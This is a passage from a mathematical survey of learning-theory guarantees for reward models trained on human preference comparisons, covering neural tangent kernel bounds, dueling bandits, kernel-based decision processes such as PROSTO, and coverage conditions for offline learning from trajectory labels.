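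Finite width adds another error. If the linearised network's rewards differ from the real network's by up to e, the log-likelihood of N labels can change by up to 2Ne, which must be small compared with FREEHAND's margin ζ. Zhu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear rewards directly, but their bound contains a term proportional to the size of the reward's second derivatives, which more data does not remove. For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, these derivatives shrink as 1/√m, where m is the width, so widening the network shrinks the term towards zero. However, the bound also contains the number of parameters, which grows with m unless the sum over eigenvalues replaces it.

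Finally, FREEHAND defines its pessimism through a minimisation, without a penalty formula. For the kernel ball, the linear penalty provides a formula that a learner can calculate for a given policy from kernel values between trajectories. Finding the best policy is harder, because the penalty applies to whole trajectories and a backward pass like PEVI's cannot optimise it.

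## 2024 to 2026: neural networks trained on comparisons

Researchers usually train reward networks on comparisons by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Tangent-kernel analyses of this loss began in work on search engines. Jia and Wang (2022), in *Learning Neural Ranking Models Online from Implicit User Feedback*, trained a wide network on pairs of documents, one clicked and one skipped, and bounded its error in the predicted preference probability. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, bounded the error in the reward difference. In both papers the learner chooses what to compare. An offline bound for neural networks followed in 2025, but it does not use tangent kernels.

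### The error of an estimated reward difference

In each of T rounds, the learner of Verma and colleagues sees a prompt with K candidate responses, picks two of them and receives a label. It then refits the network f to all the labels so far by minimising

−(1/m) Σ log s(f(winner) − f(loser)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where m is the width. Because labels depend only on differences, the features are differences of gradients at θ₀, z(x, x′) = (g(x) − g(x′))/√m. The inner product of two such vectors is the difference kernel from the previous section, with single responses in place of trajectories.

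Let V be (λ/γ)I plus the sum of zzᵀ over the compared pairs, where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated reward difference between any two candidates of the same round is at most

w√(zᵀV⁻¹z) + 2ε, where w = (1/γ)√(D + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/γ) + 1

B is at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), the smoothness term from NeuralUCB, where H is the tangent-kernel matrix on all TK candidates. The linearisation error ε shrinks as m^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the link-slope penalty 1/γ is 9.5. Unlike NeuraLCB's confidence width, w does not shrink to zero as the network widens.

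The effective dimension D is log det(I + (γ/λ) Σ zzᵀ), where the sum runs over all pairs of candidates in all rounds. This definition omits the usual division by a logarithm. Verma and colleagues expect D to exceed the effective dimension for single items because the sum contains many more vectors. By this reference's calculation, the increase is small or absent. The zzᵀ terms of one round add up to at most K times the sum of the single-item terms ggᵀ/m. With γ = 0.105 and K ≤ 9 candidates, Kγ is below 1, so D is no larger than the single-item log-determinant for the same λ.

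Their online learner has regret of order (√D/γ + B√(λ/γ))√(TD).

### What changes from squared loss

With squared loss, the best weights of a linearised network have an explicit formula. Cross-entropy has none, so the proof relies on the loss having zero gradient at its minimum:

(1/m) Σ [s(f(x₁) − f(x₂)) − y](g(x₁) − g(x₂)) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0

Here y is 1 if x₁ won and 0 otherwise. Let θ* be weights at which the linearised network gives the true rewards. By the mean value theorem, the gap between the predicted and true probabilities equals the gap between the predicted and true reward differences, multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve at some point between them. If that slope is at least γ, the equation bounds the distance between θ and θ*, with the label noise multiplied by 1/γ.

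This factor is probably larger than necessary. The slope s(1 − s) is also the variance of a label, so nearly certain labels contain less noise, but the proof treats the noise as equally large everywhere. In large samples, the standard error for a single pair grows only as √(1/γ).

The proof also has a gap, again by this reference's reading. It defines γ from the true reward differences, but the mean value theorem uses the slope at a point between the true difference and the *fitted* one, and the fitted difference may be larger than 2. Suppose one item is truly better by 2 and the log contains ten comparisons of the pair. The better item wins all ten with probability 0.28. If it does, the two feature vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and λ is about equal to γ, then the fitted difference is 3.9 and the average slope between 2 and 3.9 is only half of γ. For the linearised network, one can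 close the gap by restricting the fitted differences on the compared pairs to at most 2. This constraint is convex, and the bound keeps the same constants.

Training must also reach a gradient of exactly zero, whereas Jia and Wang allow a finite number of gradient steps and include an error term that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. When λ = 1, the width must exceed a constant times T¹⁴, multiplied by factors for depth and logarithms. For 10,000 comparisons, T¹⁴ alone is 10^56 units per layer.

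### A bound for every pair

Verma and colleagues apply their result directly to language models. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, they describe the error theorem as "a theoretical guarantee on the quality of the learned reward model". They add that it bounds the error for any pair of responses and could be used to evaluate a reward model. The versions differ on what the regret theorems guarantee. In 2024, they wrote that the theorems guarantee more efficient online training of language models. In 2025, they wrote that the theorems guarantee the selection of responses with high rewards, and they inferred the gain in efficiency from that.

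The 2025 version adds an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote 50 responses per prompt and an existing reward model supplied the simulated preferences. The algorithms found responses with higher rewards than linear or random selection did. The paper does not test whether training on such responses improves a language model, leaving that to future work.

The claim about the reward model is correct in that the bound holds for every pair of candidates, but the bound is small only for pairs that the data cover. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, and the log compares a with b 10,000 times. Let δ = 0.1 and λ/γ = 1. For a fixed log, D needs to include only the compared pairs, because the proof uses no others. This gives D = 9.9 and w = 39.7.

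| Pair | Feature norm | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| a and c | 1.22 | 48.6 |

No reward difference can exceed 2, so the second bound contains no information. Even the first bound is at least 13 times the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is at most 0.031.

### An offline bound without tangent kernels

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) estimate a reward function from a fixed log of N comparisons by maximising the likelihood over a class of deep ReLU networks. Their policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward. They don't analyse how training would find the maximum-likelihood network.

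The true reward must be a smooth function of d inputs, with smoothness β (roughly the number of bounded derivatives). Apart from constants and logarithms, the average squared error of the reward is then at most of order

√A · d^(⌊β⌋+1) · N^(−β/(d+2β)) / (γκ_Λ)

where A is the number of actions and κ_Λ measures coverage.

κ_Λ is defined using a graph whose nodes are the actions, with each pair of actions weighted by its share of the comparisons. It is a lower bound on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If half of the comparisons are between a and b and half are between b and c, this eigenvalue is 0.5, although nobody compared a with c. If c appears in no comparison, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound in the guarantee is infinite. The policy is not pessimistic, so the log has to cover every action, including bad ones. If there are A actions and every pair is compared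 equally often, the eigenvalue is 2/(A − 1), which is tiny if every possible text counts as an action.

The condition also pools all prompts, so it is not sufficient by itself. Suppose the log contains only comparisons of a with b on medical prompts and of b with c on legal ones. The pooled graph is connected, but the log contains no information about c on medical prompts. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that the choice of pair doesn't depend on the prompt.

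Luo and colleagues raise the squared error to the power 1/3 to get the policy's loss. They improve the power to 1/(3 − 2α) when preferences are clear, meaning that the best action's chance of winning is rarely close to 1/2. Here α runs from 0 (no condition) to 1 (a clear gap on every prompt).

A simpler argument does better. The greedy policy's loss on a prompt is at most the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one. Averaging over prompts gives a loss of order the *square root* of the squared error, with no condition on preferences. A standard argument for clear preferences then improves the power from 1/2 to 1/(2 − α), which is better than the printed one for every α below 1. With d = 10 and β = 2, the data needed to halve the loss change as follows, ignoring logarithms:

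| Preferences | Printed power | Simpler argument |
|---|---|---|
| No condition (α = 0) | 2.1 million times as many comparisons | 16,000 times |
| Clear gap (α close to 1) | 128 times | 128 times |

The constants make the bound uninformative at any realistic size. For the same d and β, the factors that depend only on N, d and β keep the bound on the squared error above 1 until N reaches about 10^65.

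The experiments were much more encouraging. Luo and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers and 4 to 4,096 units per layer on 16,384 simulated comparisons between two actions. Networks of many sizes came close to the lowest loss. The loss rose as they replaced more of the labels with nearly random ones.

Clear preferences help here because the policy only has to rank the actions, but they also increase the link-slope penalty. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses reward networks that take a language model's embeddings as input and assumes that preference probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. This assumption is compatible with assuming clear preferences, but preferences that satisfy both must be far from unanimous.

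### Adding pessimism to the tangent-kernel bound

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) removes the need for data that cover every action. It fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic and guarantees that the resulting policy is comparable to any data-covered policy in its search class. The theorem uses the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, and applies to the exact solution of a minimax problem.

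The error theorem of Verma and colleagues leads to a similar result with an explicit penalty. The following derivation is this reference's own assembly. For each prompt, fix a reference response b, for the same reason as in FREEHAND, and score every response a by a lower bound on its advantage over b:

L(a) = f(a) − f(b) − w√(z(a, b)ᵀV⁻¹z(a, b))

The learner picks the response with the highest score. If the error bound holds and ε is negligible, the usual argument for pessimism limits its loss to twice the penalty of the target policy's response a*. Averaging over prompts gives

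suboptimality ≤ 2w × E[√(z(a*, b)ᵀV⁻¹z(a*, b))]

with an extra 4ε for linearisation. In the example with three responses, if a is the target and b the reference, the loss is at most 0.79.

The log must cover the response used as the reference. If c is the reference, a and b each get a penalty of 48.6 and c gets zero, so the learner chooses c even if it is the worst of the three. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which avoids the problem here.

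They also warn that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network. In the lazy regime, the penalty above needs no matrix over parameters. With n logged pairs, difference-kernel matrix K and μ = λ/γ,

zᵀV⁻¹z = (k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + μI)⁻¹k)/μ

where k(z, z) is the difference kernel of the new pair with itself and the vector k contains its kernel values with the logged pairs. For 10,000 comparisons, K has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

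The result applies to real logged preferences only if each label's noise averages zero given the two items and all earlier labels. The log may come from a system that was learning at the time, as Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also allow, but pairs taken from a single ranking violate the condition. If a ranking puts a above b and b above c, then a must beat c, so the third label contains no fresh noise. Jia and Wang avoid a similar problem by training only on pairs that share no document. Removing ambiguous comparisons after seeing their labels can also bias the noise.

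The loss must pull the weights towards their starting point, as the previous section explained, and here λ must be greater than γ. The network must also satisfy the width condition, which no real network does.

The theorem covers only the TK candidates in H, but a policy has to answer prompts it has never seen. One could add any finite number of future candidates to H, but this would require a wider network and possibly a larger B. Alternatively, one could assume that the true reward lies in the tangent kernel's function space and has norm at most B there. This assumption covers all inputs at once.

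### Kernels without a network

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, make this kind of assumption for a general kernel and do not use a network. They fit a regularised logistic regression with the difference kernel and prove confidence sets for it. Their online algorithm uses these sets to choose pairs.

These confidence sets depend on much the same quantities as the neural theorem: a log-determinant of the difference kernel, the norm of the reward function and the link-slope penalty. But they avoid most of the difficulties above. The loss is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum, and a limit on the function's norm keeps the fitted differences in the range where the slope is at least γ. There is no width condition or linearisation error, and repeated prompts cause no problems.

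The offline derivation also works with such a confidence set. If a learner used the infinite-width tangent kernel, the guarantee would apply to the kernel method that a very wide network approximates. For a fixed log, the neural theorem adds only that a trained network behaves like this kernel method, and it proves this only for networks too wide to build. The kernel method would also lack any advantage an ordinary network gains by learning features.

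### Choosing pairs and missing labels

In the offline bound, the logged data determine the feature norms, but a learner that can still request labels can reduce them. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) keep the same confidence width w but also let the learner choose the prompt, selecting the one with the most uncertain pair of responses. They state that the largest loss on any prompt then shrinks as √(D/T), an improvement of about a factor of √D over earlier methods.

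This rate relies on a lemma that bounds every feature norm through the smallest eigenvalue of V, which has to grow with T. But T comparisons span at most T directions, so in a network with more parameters than comparisons, V keeps its initial value of λ/γ in some direction, and the lemma's bound does not improve with more data. A learner that always requested a label for the pair with the largest norm would not need the lemma. The determinant argument used for NeuraLCB would bound all norms by √(2D/T) after T labels, provided none exceeds 1 at the start. Multiplying by w gives a loss of order D/(γ√T), without the claimed improvement.

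*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from labels that may arrive late or never. The learner waits at most M rounds for each label, which arrives in time with a known probability ρ. It records a missing label as 0, as if the first item had lost, and multiplies each recorded win by 1/ρ to correct the bias, so a win counts as 1.25 when ρ = 0.8. In the paper's theorem for linear rewards, the delay multiplies the regret by M/ρ.

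A finished log has no pending labels, so the factor M should disappear. If the log marks which labels are missing, and whether people skip a pair doesn't depend on which item they prefer, the learner can drop the skipped pairs. This leaves ρn of the n labels, which raises the error by a factor of about √(1/ρ) instead of 1/ρ.

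## 2026: kernel decision processes with trajectory comparisons

Verma and colleagues compare single responses, so their learner never has to plan ahead. In the online multi-step version, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state in each of K rounds, and a person gives a one-bit label indicating which trajectory is better. The learner sees the states and actions but no rewards. Its regret for the round is the value of the best policy minus the average value of the two policies it ran.

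In 2021, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee studied this problem with preferences that depend on d features of the whole trajectory. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to general function classes, with regret of order √K times a polynomial in the horizon and the complexity of the class. Both algorithms search over a large set of policies, which is rarely feasible. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) credit a 2023 paper by Wu and Sun with the first efficient algorithm for linear problems, which explores by adding random noise to its estimates. Their algorithm, PROSTO, extends this idea to kernels.

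Let z be a state-action pair with kernel features φ(z) of length at most 1. Pavlovic and colleagues assume that the reward is the same function of z at every step, with kernel norm at most 1, and that the probability density of each next state is also such a function. Their results are for Matérn kernels, a standard family with adjustable smoothness ν. With d-dimensional inputs, the j-th eigenvalue of a Matérn kernel shrinks as j^−α, where α = 1 + 2ν/d, so α is close to 1 when the functions are rough and have many inputs.

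The printed limit on the density is too strict, by this reference's own calculation. A function with norm at most 1 never exceeds 1 here. The states lie in a unit cube, so a density of at most 1 can integrate to 1 only if it equals 1 everywhere. The next state would then be uniformly random, whatever the learner did. Allowing a larger norm B fixes this but multiplies parts of the bound by powers of B.

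### How PROSTO chooses its policies

Each round has four steps:

1. **Fit the reward.** PROSTO runs a regularised logistic regression on the labels so far. The input for each label is x, the sum of φ(z) along the first trajectory minus the same sum along the second. The regulariser has weight λ_r.
2. **Draw noise.** It draws two independent random functions from a Gaussian process, one for each policy. The standard deviation at z is β_r√(φ(z)ᵀW⁻¹φ(z)), where β_r is the confidence width for the reward and W = λ_r I + the sum of xxᵀ.
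3. **Work backwards.** For each policy, Q̂_h is the fitted reward, plus the noise, plus a kernel regression estimate of the next state's value, plus an ordinary exploration bonus for that estimate. The regression has its own regulariser λ_v. PROSTO clips the result to a range that is symmetric about zero, because the noise can be negative.
4. **Run both policies.** Each picks the action with the highest Q̂_h. PROSTO records the transitions and the new label.

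PARTED's trajectory kernel has a separate block of features for each step. PROSTO instead sums the features across steps, which is possible because all steps share one reward function. Moving reward from one step to another then changes the scores, so the problem that kept PARTED's penalty from shrinking does not arise. A constant added to every reward still cannot be recovered from the labels, but this is harmless here.

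The noise replaces a bonus that the learner could not calculate. The uncertainty about a trajectory's total reward depends on every state in it, and the learner does not know in advance which states it will reach. Adding up a bonus for each step would not work well either, because errors at different steps can cancel, as in PARTED's example with actions A and B. A random function accounts for this cancellation because its values along the trajectory add up like rewards, and their sum has a standard deviation of β_r times the norm of the whole trajectory.

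With a probability of about 0.159, the noise makes the first policy's estimated advantage over the second at least as large as the best policy's true advantage, apart from small errors. VIPeR relies on the same chance that noise exceeds one standard deviation, but needs many networks to make failure unlikely. PROSTO needs only one draw per policy because it gets a new chance every round, and its proof uses a factor of about 6 to account for the rounds in which the noise isn't large enough.

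### Covering functions that have infinite norm

The next-state regression again needs a covering number. Kernel analyses usually cover a ball of functions with bounded norm, but PROSTO's value functions contain noise that is not in any such ball.

A draw from the original Gaussian process is the sum of g_j √μ_j ψ_j, where μ_j and ψ_j are the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions and the g_j are independent standard Gaussian variables. Its variance at any point z is the sum of μ_j ψ_j(z)², which equals k(z, z) and is finite. But its squared kernel norm is the sum of the g_j², which is infinite. A finite number of comparisons reduces the randomness in only finitely many directions, so the norm stays infinite.

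Pavlovic and colleagues solve this with a 2008 result by van der Vaart and van Zanten. With high probability, a sampled function is within ε, at every point, of some function in a ball of finite radius. It is therefore enough to cover that ball and accept an extra error of ε. The comparisons can only make the process less variable, so the same argument covers PROSTO's noise. The logarithm of the covering number is of order

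(β_r / (√λ_r · ε))^(2/(α−1))

plus a small term for the failure probability. At α = 1.1 the exponent is 20, so halving ε multiplies this by about a million. In a linear problem, ε could be tiny at almost no cost.

PROSTO therefore must set ε, λ_r and λ_v together. A small ε increases the covering number, while a large one adds an error of order ε√K to the confidence width. Raising λ_r and λ_v makes the estimates smoother and easier to cover, but also biases them towards zero. Up to logarithmic factors, both regularisers grow as K^(2/(α+1)), and ε shrinks as K^(−(α−1)/(2(α+1))).

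### The regret bound

With high probability, the total regret after K rounds is at most of order

(1/γ) × max(H^2.5 K^(1 − (α−1)²/(2α(α+1))), H³ K^(1 − (α−1)/(2(α+1))))

up to logarithms. The link-slope penalty 1/γ covers reward differences from −H to H. The bound grows more slowly than K for every α above 1, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For very smooth kernels, with large α, it approaches √K. The first term always has the higher power of K. By this reference's calculation it should also have H³ instead of H^2.5, because the proof sums the next-state bonuses over H steps and then drops that factor of H in the following line.

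The constants make the noise very large compared with the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. With H = 10, the link-slope penalty is 22,028. The regret calculation uses a form of β_r that is at least 3H√λ_r/γ, so the noise starts with a standard deviation of at least 660,000 wherever φ(z) has length 1. At α = 1.1, the standard deviation would still be above 550,000 after a million comparisons, even if they all gave information in the same direction.

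Pavlovic and colleagues simulated PROSTO with two-dimensional states, one-dimensional actions and standard test functions as rewards. Average regret fell towards zero over five runs. Total regret stayed below the predicted power of K, but when the exponent is close to 1, almost any algorithm that learns something would do the same. The running time is polynomial in K but of high degree. Sampling the noise takes order K^(6d/min(ν, 1)) operations, which is K^18 for three dimensions and ν of at least 1.

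### An error in an earlier proof

In 2023, Vakili (also a co-author of the PROSTO paper) and Olkhovskaya stated a much better regret bound for learners that see a reward after every step. The bound grows as K^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which matches the lower bound for one-step problems. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, found an error in the proof, and Pavlovic and colleagues accept the objection.

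The 2023 algorithm divides the state-action space into small regions and fits a separate regression in each. Its proof covers the value functions on one region at a time, which keeps the covering number small. But the regression target is the value of the *next* state, which can be in any region. Maran and colleagues point out that in a problem with finitely many states, the same shortcut would mean covering the value of a single state. That would immediately give the best possible rate, but the step is known to be wrong.

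Their own algorithm approximates the problem with a different linear model in each region. Its regret is sublinear for all Matérn kernels, but they know of no way to run it in polynomial time. PROSTO cannot use regions like this because each label describes a whole trajectory, and the regions a trajectory will pass through are not known beforehand. PROSTO therefore covers the value functions on the whole space, which is sound but gives a slower rate. Even with a reward at every step, it is unknown whether the single-step rate is achievable.

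### The rate for a ReLU network

Pavlovic and colleagues mention the tangent kernel as a connection to neural networks but don't work out what their bound implies for such networks. The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.

Take a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are unit vectors with d coordinates. As *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) explains, the eigenfunctions of its tangent kernel are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials on the sphere, and the eigenvalues shrink as k^−d, where k is the degree. (Without bias terms in the network, the eigenvalues for odd degrees from 3 upwards are zero.) *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) notes that one must also count how many harmonics share each degree. There are of order k^(d−2), so the j-th eigenvalue shrinks as j^(−d/(d−1)),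 the rate in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022). The eigenvalue decay exponent is therefore

α = 1 + 1/(d − 1)

Substituting this into PROSTO's bound gives a regret bound of order K^(1 − 1/(2d(2d−1))). Halving the corresponding bound on average regret requires 2^(2d(2d−1)) times as many rounds. For d = 11, α is 1.1, the regret bound grows as K^0.998, and halving the average requires 2^462, or about 10^139, times as many rounds.

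The other results can be compared by treating the kernel as a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 on a surface of d − 1 dimensions, which has the same eigenvalue decay:

| Result, at d = 11 | Feedback | Regret | Increase in rounds that halves average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reward at every step | K^1.41 | None is enough |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | One label per pair of trajectories | K^0.998 | 2^462 |
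| Maran and colleagues | Reward at every step | K^0.976 | 2^42, or 4.4 trillion |
| Lower bound for smooth bandits | Reward, one step only | K^0.955 | 2^22, or 4.2 million |

The last row is a limit on every algorithm, so even an ideal method would learn slowly over such a rich class of functions. The gap between 2^22 and 2^462 comes from both the difficulty of planning over several steps and the looseness of the proof. The exploration bonus for a ReLU kernel cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs, and using this fact to cover the bonuses tightens the proof, reducing 2^462 to 2^242.

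With H = 10, the bound would also be uninformative for about the first 10^2,700 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, because until then it exceeds the largest possible regret of 10 per round. Smoother activations would give a better exponent. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* shows that the eigenvalues shrink faster for tanh and Gaussian activations than for ReLU, so those networks can represent fewer functions with a given norm.

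### Are the eigenfunctions bounded?

PROSTO's theorem also assumes that no eigenfunction exceeds a common bound F anywhere. The usual spherical harmonics violate this when d is at least 3. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) gives the number of harmonics of degree k as

N(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × (k + d − 3 choose d − 2)

One of these harmonics, which peaks at a single point of the sphere, has a maximum of √N(d, k). This maximum grows without limit as k increases. For d = 11 and k = 10, N is 140,998 and the maximum is about 375. All harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue, so one could combine them into a basis with lower peaks, but the theorem would need a single bound that holds for every degree.

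The proof doesn't seem to need the assumption in this form. It uses F to control sums of μ_j ψ_j(z)² over the small eigenvalues. At every point of the sphere, the squares of all the harmonics of degree k sum to exactly N(d, k), so they average 1. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) uses this identity to bound the information gain of tangent kernels. Information gain is the largest log-determinant that a given number of inputs can produce, and *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that it equals the effective dimension up to logarithmic factors. For the ReLU kernel, information gain grows as K^((d−1)/d), up to logarithms, which is the rate K^(1/α) that PROSTO's proof requires.

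The same identity should work for the covering numbers of balls with bounded norm. The argument about noise also uses results for Matérn kernels on a cube, so extending it would require proving the equivalent results on a sphere. The method would therefore probably give the exponent of 0.998 for a ReLU network, but the theorem as printed does not cover that case.

### Square-root regret for general classes

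*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves regret of order √T over T episodes for general function classes. The exponent is much smaller than in the K^0.998 bound, but the new bound also contains a complexity measure called the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension. An eluder dimension is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a learner that has fitted all the earlier inputs can still be wrong about each new one. The dual episodic version applies this idea to comparisons between whole trajectories. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF* (2025) had already proved √T regret in terms of an eluder dimension, for an algorithm that samples value functions at random.

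For linear problems with d features, the new dimension is of order dH, and the regret is at most of order

dH√T × max(H^(3/2), 1/κ)

Mao and colleagues describe κ as a problem-dependent constant. If κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, as it usually is, the maximum at H = 10 is 22,028 instead of 32. They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This is fair for how the regret grows with T, but the factor 1/κ can still make the regret much larger when learning from preferences.

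A tangent kernel has infinitely many features, so one would have to replace d with the effective dimension, which can grow as T^0.91 at α = 1.1. Multiplying this by √T gives a bound that grows faster than T. Even if only the square root of the effective dimension appeared, the bound would be of order T^0.955, the same as the lower bound in the table. The √T rate is therefore informative for classes of fixed complexity, such as linear ones, but not for wide ReLU networks with many inputs.

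For one-step problems, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) shows that a global eluder dimension necessarily introduces an unfavourable dependence on the link-slope penalty. It defines a more local dimension that adds no such factor for linear and kernel classes. This suggests that PROSTO's penalty, which uses the flattest part of the preference curve everywhere, may be larger than necessary.

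### What an offline version would need

PROSTO's proof relies on exploration. When the algorithm runs an unfamiliar trajectory, it adds that trajectory to W, so it cannot keep encountering large uncertainties. With a fixed log, the same argument controls only the uncertainty of the logged pairs. An offline version would need a coverage assumption to extend this control to the target policy. Ren and Xie show one way to do this for preference labels. They bound the error in a policy's total reward, relative to the logging policy, by the square root of H times the state-action coverage times the variance of the reward error over logged trajectories.

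The learner would also have to be pessimistic. For the next-state value, this only means subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. The reward noise is harder to adapt, because an offline learner returns a single policy and cannot rely on a draw that works one time in six. It could make many draws and judge each policy by its lowest value across them, as VIPeR does with its networks. But the noise in the constant that the labels do not determine does not shrink as the log grows, so the learner would have to compare whole policies with a fixed reference, as FREEHAND does. A backward pass can find the best policy for one draw, but not the policy with the best worst case over all the draws.

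The offline problem is easier in one respect, because the learner can split the log by step, as VIPeR does, which removes the covering number. With λ_r and λ_v of order N^(1/(α+1)) for N comparisons, the suboptimality would shrink as N^(−(α−1)/(2(α+1))) if the log covers the target policy. For the ReLU kernel with d = 11, halving the suboptimality would then take 2^42 times as many comparisons instead of 2^462. Splitting would not change the link-slope penalty, which comes from the labels.

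## 2025 and 2026: how much coverage trajectory labels require

In the worst case, the 2023 guarantee of Zhan and colleagues depends on trajectory coverage, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their lower bound rules out any guarantee that needs only state-action coverage. In 2025, Jia and colleagues proved that state-action coverage is enough if rewards add up over steps and one memoryless policy produced the log.

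### From errors on the log to errors under a new policy

Suppose a learner fits step rewards to the total scores of logged trajectories. The fitted totals may be accurate on the log, but they need to be accurate on the trajectories of a different policy.

In a two-step example with one state per step, the logging policy chooses between actions A and B by coin toss. At both steps, the fitted reward is 0.15 too high for A and 0.05 too low for B.

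| Trajectory | Share of the log | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| AB | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| BA | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| BB | 1/4 | −0.1 |

The average squared error on the log is 0.03. For a policy that always picks A, it is 0.09, three times as large, and no other choice of errors gives a higher ratio for this policy. With H steps, the highest ratio is H + 1, or 21 at H = 20, whereas a bound based on trajectory coverage would allow 2^H.

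The ratio stays small because the coin tosses are independent. If errors at the two steps cancel in AB, they generally add up in AA or BB, which the log also contains. The exception is a constant added at one step and subtracted at the other, the shift that kept PARTED's penalty from shrinking. It cancels in every trajectory, including the new policy's, so it is harmless.

Jia and colleagues extend this to problems with many states. Under a memoryless logging policy, the steps before and after a state are independent given that state. So if the total error is usually small, the error accumulated before a frequently visited state must be close to a fixed number, and the error after it close to that number's negative. The log rarely visits states where this fails, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often, where C is the state-action coverage. On trajectories that avoid those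 states, the errors before and after each state nearly cancel, so the total error stays small. The average squared error under the new policy is then at most of order H³C times the average on the log, up to logarithmic factors.

Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality from a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues. It has HC in place of H³C, but it bounds only the average error, which is all that a policy's value depends on. A short derivation, which is this reference's own, shows where the conditions enter. Let A_h(s, a) be the change in the expected total error when action a replaces the logging policy's choice in state s at step h, and the logging policy makes all later choices. On the log, these terms are uncorrelated across steps, so their average squares add up to at most the variance of the total error. Under a new policy, the average error changes by the sum of the averages of A_h. Each of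 those averages is at most √(C − 1) times the root mean square of A_h on the log, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

(average error under the new policy − average error on the log)² ≤ H(C − 1) × variance of the error on the log

In the coin-toss problem C = 2, so the factor is H, and equal errors at every step attain it.

### Filling in the missing rewards

The algorithm of Jia and colleagues splits the log in two. It fits a reward function to the scores in one half, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and runs any ordinary offline method on the result. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses among |R| candidate reward functions, the missing rewards add a loss of order

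H^{3/2} √(C log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here C has to cover every policy the learner might choose, since the learner fixes the rewards before choosing a policy and may pick one that exploits errors in those rewards. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic version, which learns a different reward function for each policy, needs coverage of only the best policy.

For comparisons, they replace least squares with maximum likelihood, which multiplies the bound by V e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. At V = 10, the exponential alone is 485 million. The rate of growth depends on the proof, although they attribute exponential growth to the Bradley–Terry model. Ren and Xie later obtained a much slower rate.

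Jia and colleagues also analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their bound depends on state-action coverage, but it also assumes that no policy in the class changes the log-probability of a trajectory by more than V/β, where β sets how strongly training discourages departures from a reference policy. Because the theorem covers only deterministic transitions, this assumption already limits trajectory coverage to e^{V/β}. The improvement is therefore from e^{V/β} to state-action coverage. For text, if the state is everything written so far, state-action coverage equals trajectory coverage and there is no improvement.

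### Collecting the data online

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learner that sees only total rewards can also collect its own data efficiently. Their bound uses coverability (C_cov), the best state-action coverage that a single data distribution could provide for all policies at once. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, times the logarithm of a covering number, to come within ε of the best policy. They prove that learning from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model can be equally efficient.

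Their learner fits the reward and value functions together, choosing the most optimistic pair that agrees with the data. In the online setting, fitting the reward first can fail completely, because a wrong reward function may keep the learner from collecting the trajectories that would correct it.

Chen and colleagues also found a two-step problem with known transitions, where the reward is a generalised linear function of d features. Learning from total scores in this problem requires a number of samples exponential in d, while about d²/ε² episodes are enough with a reward at each step. This doesn't contradict their upper bound, because coverability can be exponentially large in d. The difficulty is finding informative trajectories, so an offline learner can avoid it if its log already covers the best policy.

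### OPAC

Ren and Xie use a similar joint fit offline, with pessimism in place of optimism. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), keeps a current policy π and uses three losses to choose a reward function r and a critic f, which estimates the policy's Q-values. Averages in the losses are over the n logged trajectories, Y is a trajectory's score, and f(s, π) is the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes.

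- **Advantage over the log:** L₁ = Σ_h average of [f_h(s_h, π) − f_h(s_h, a_h)]
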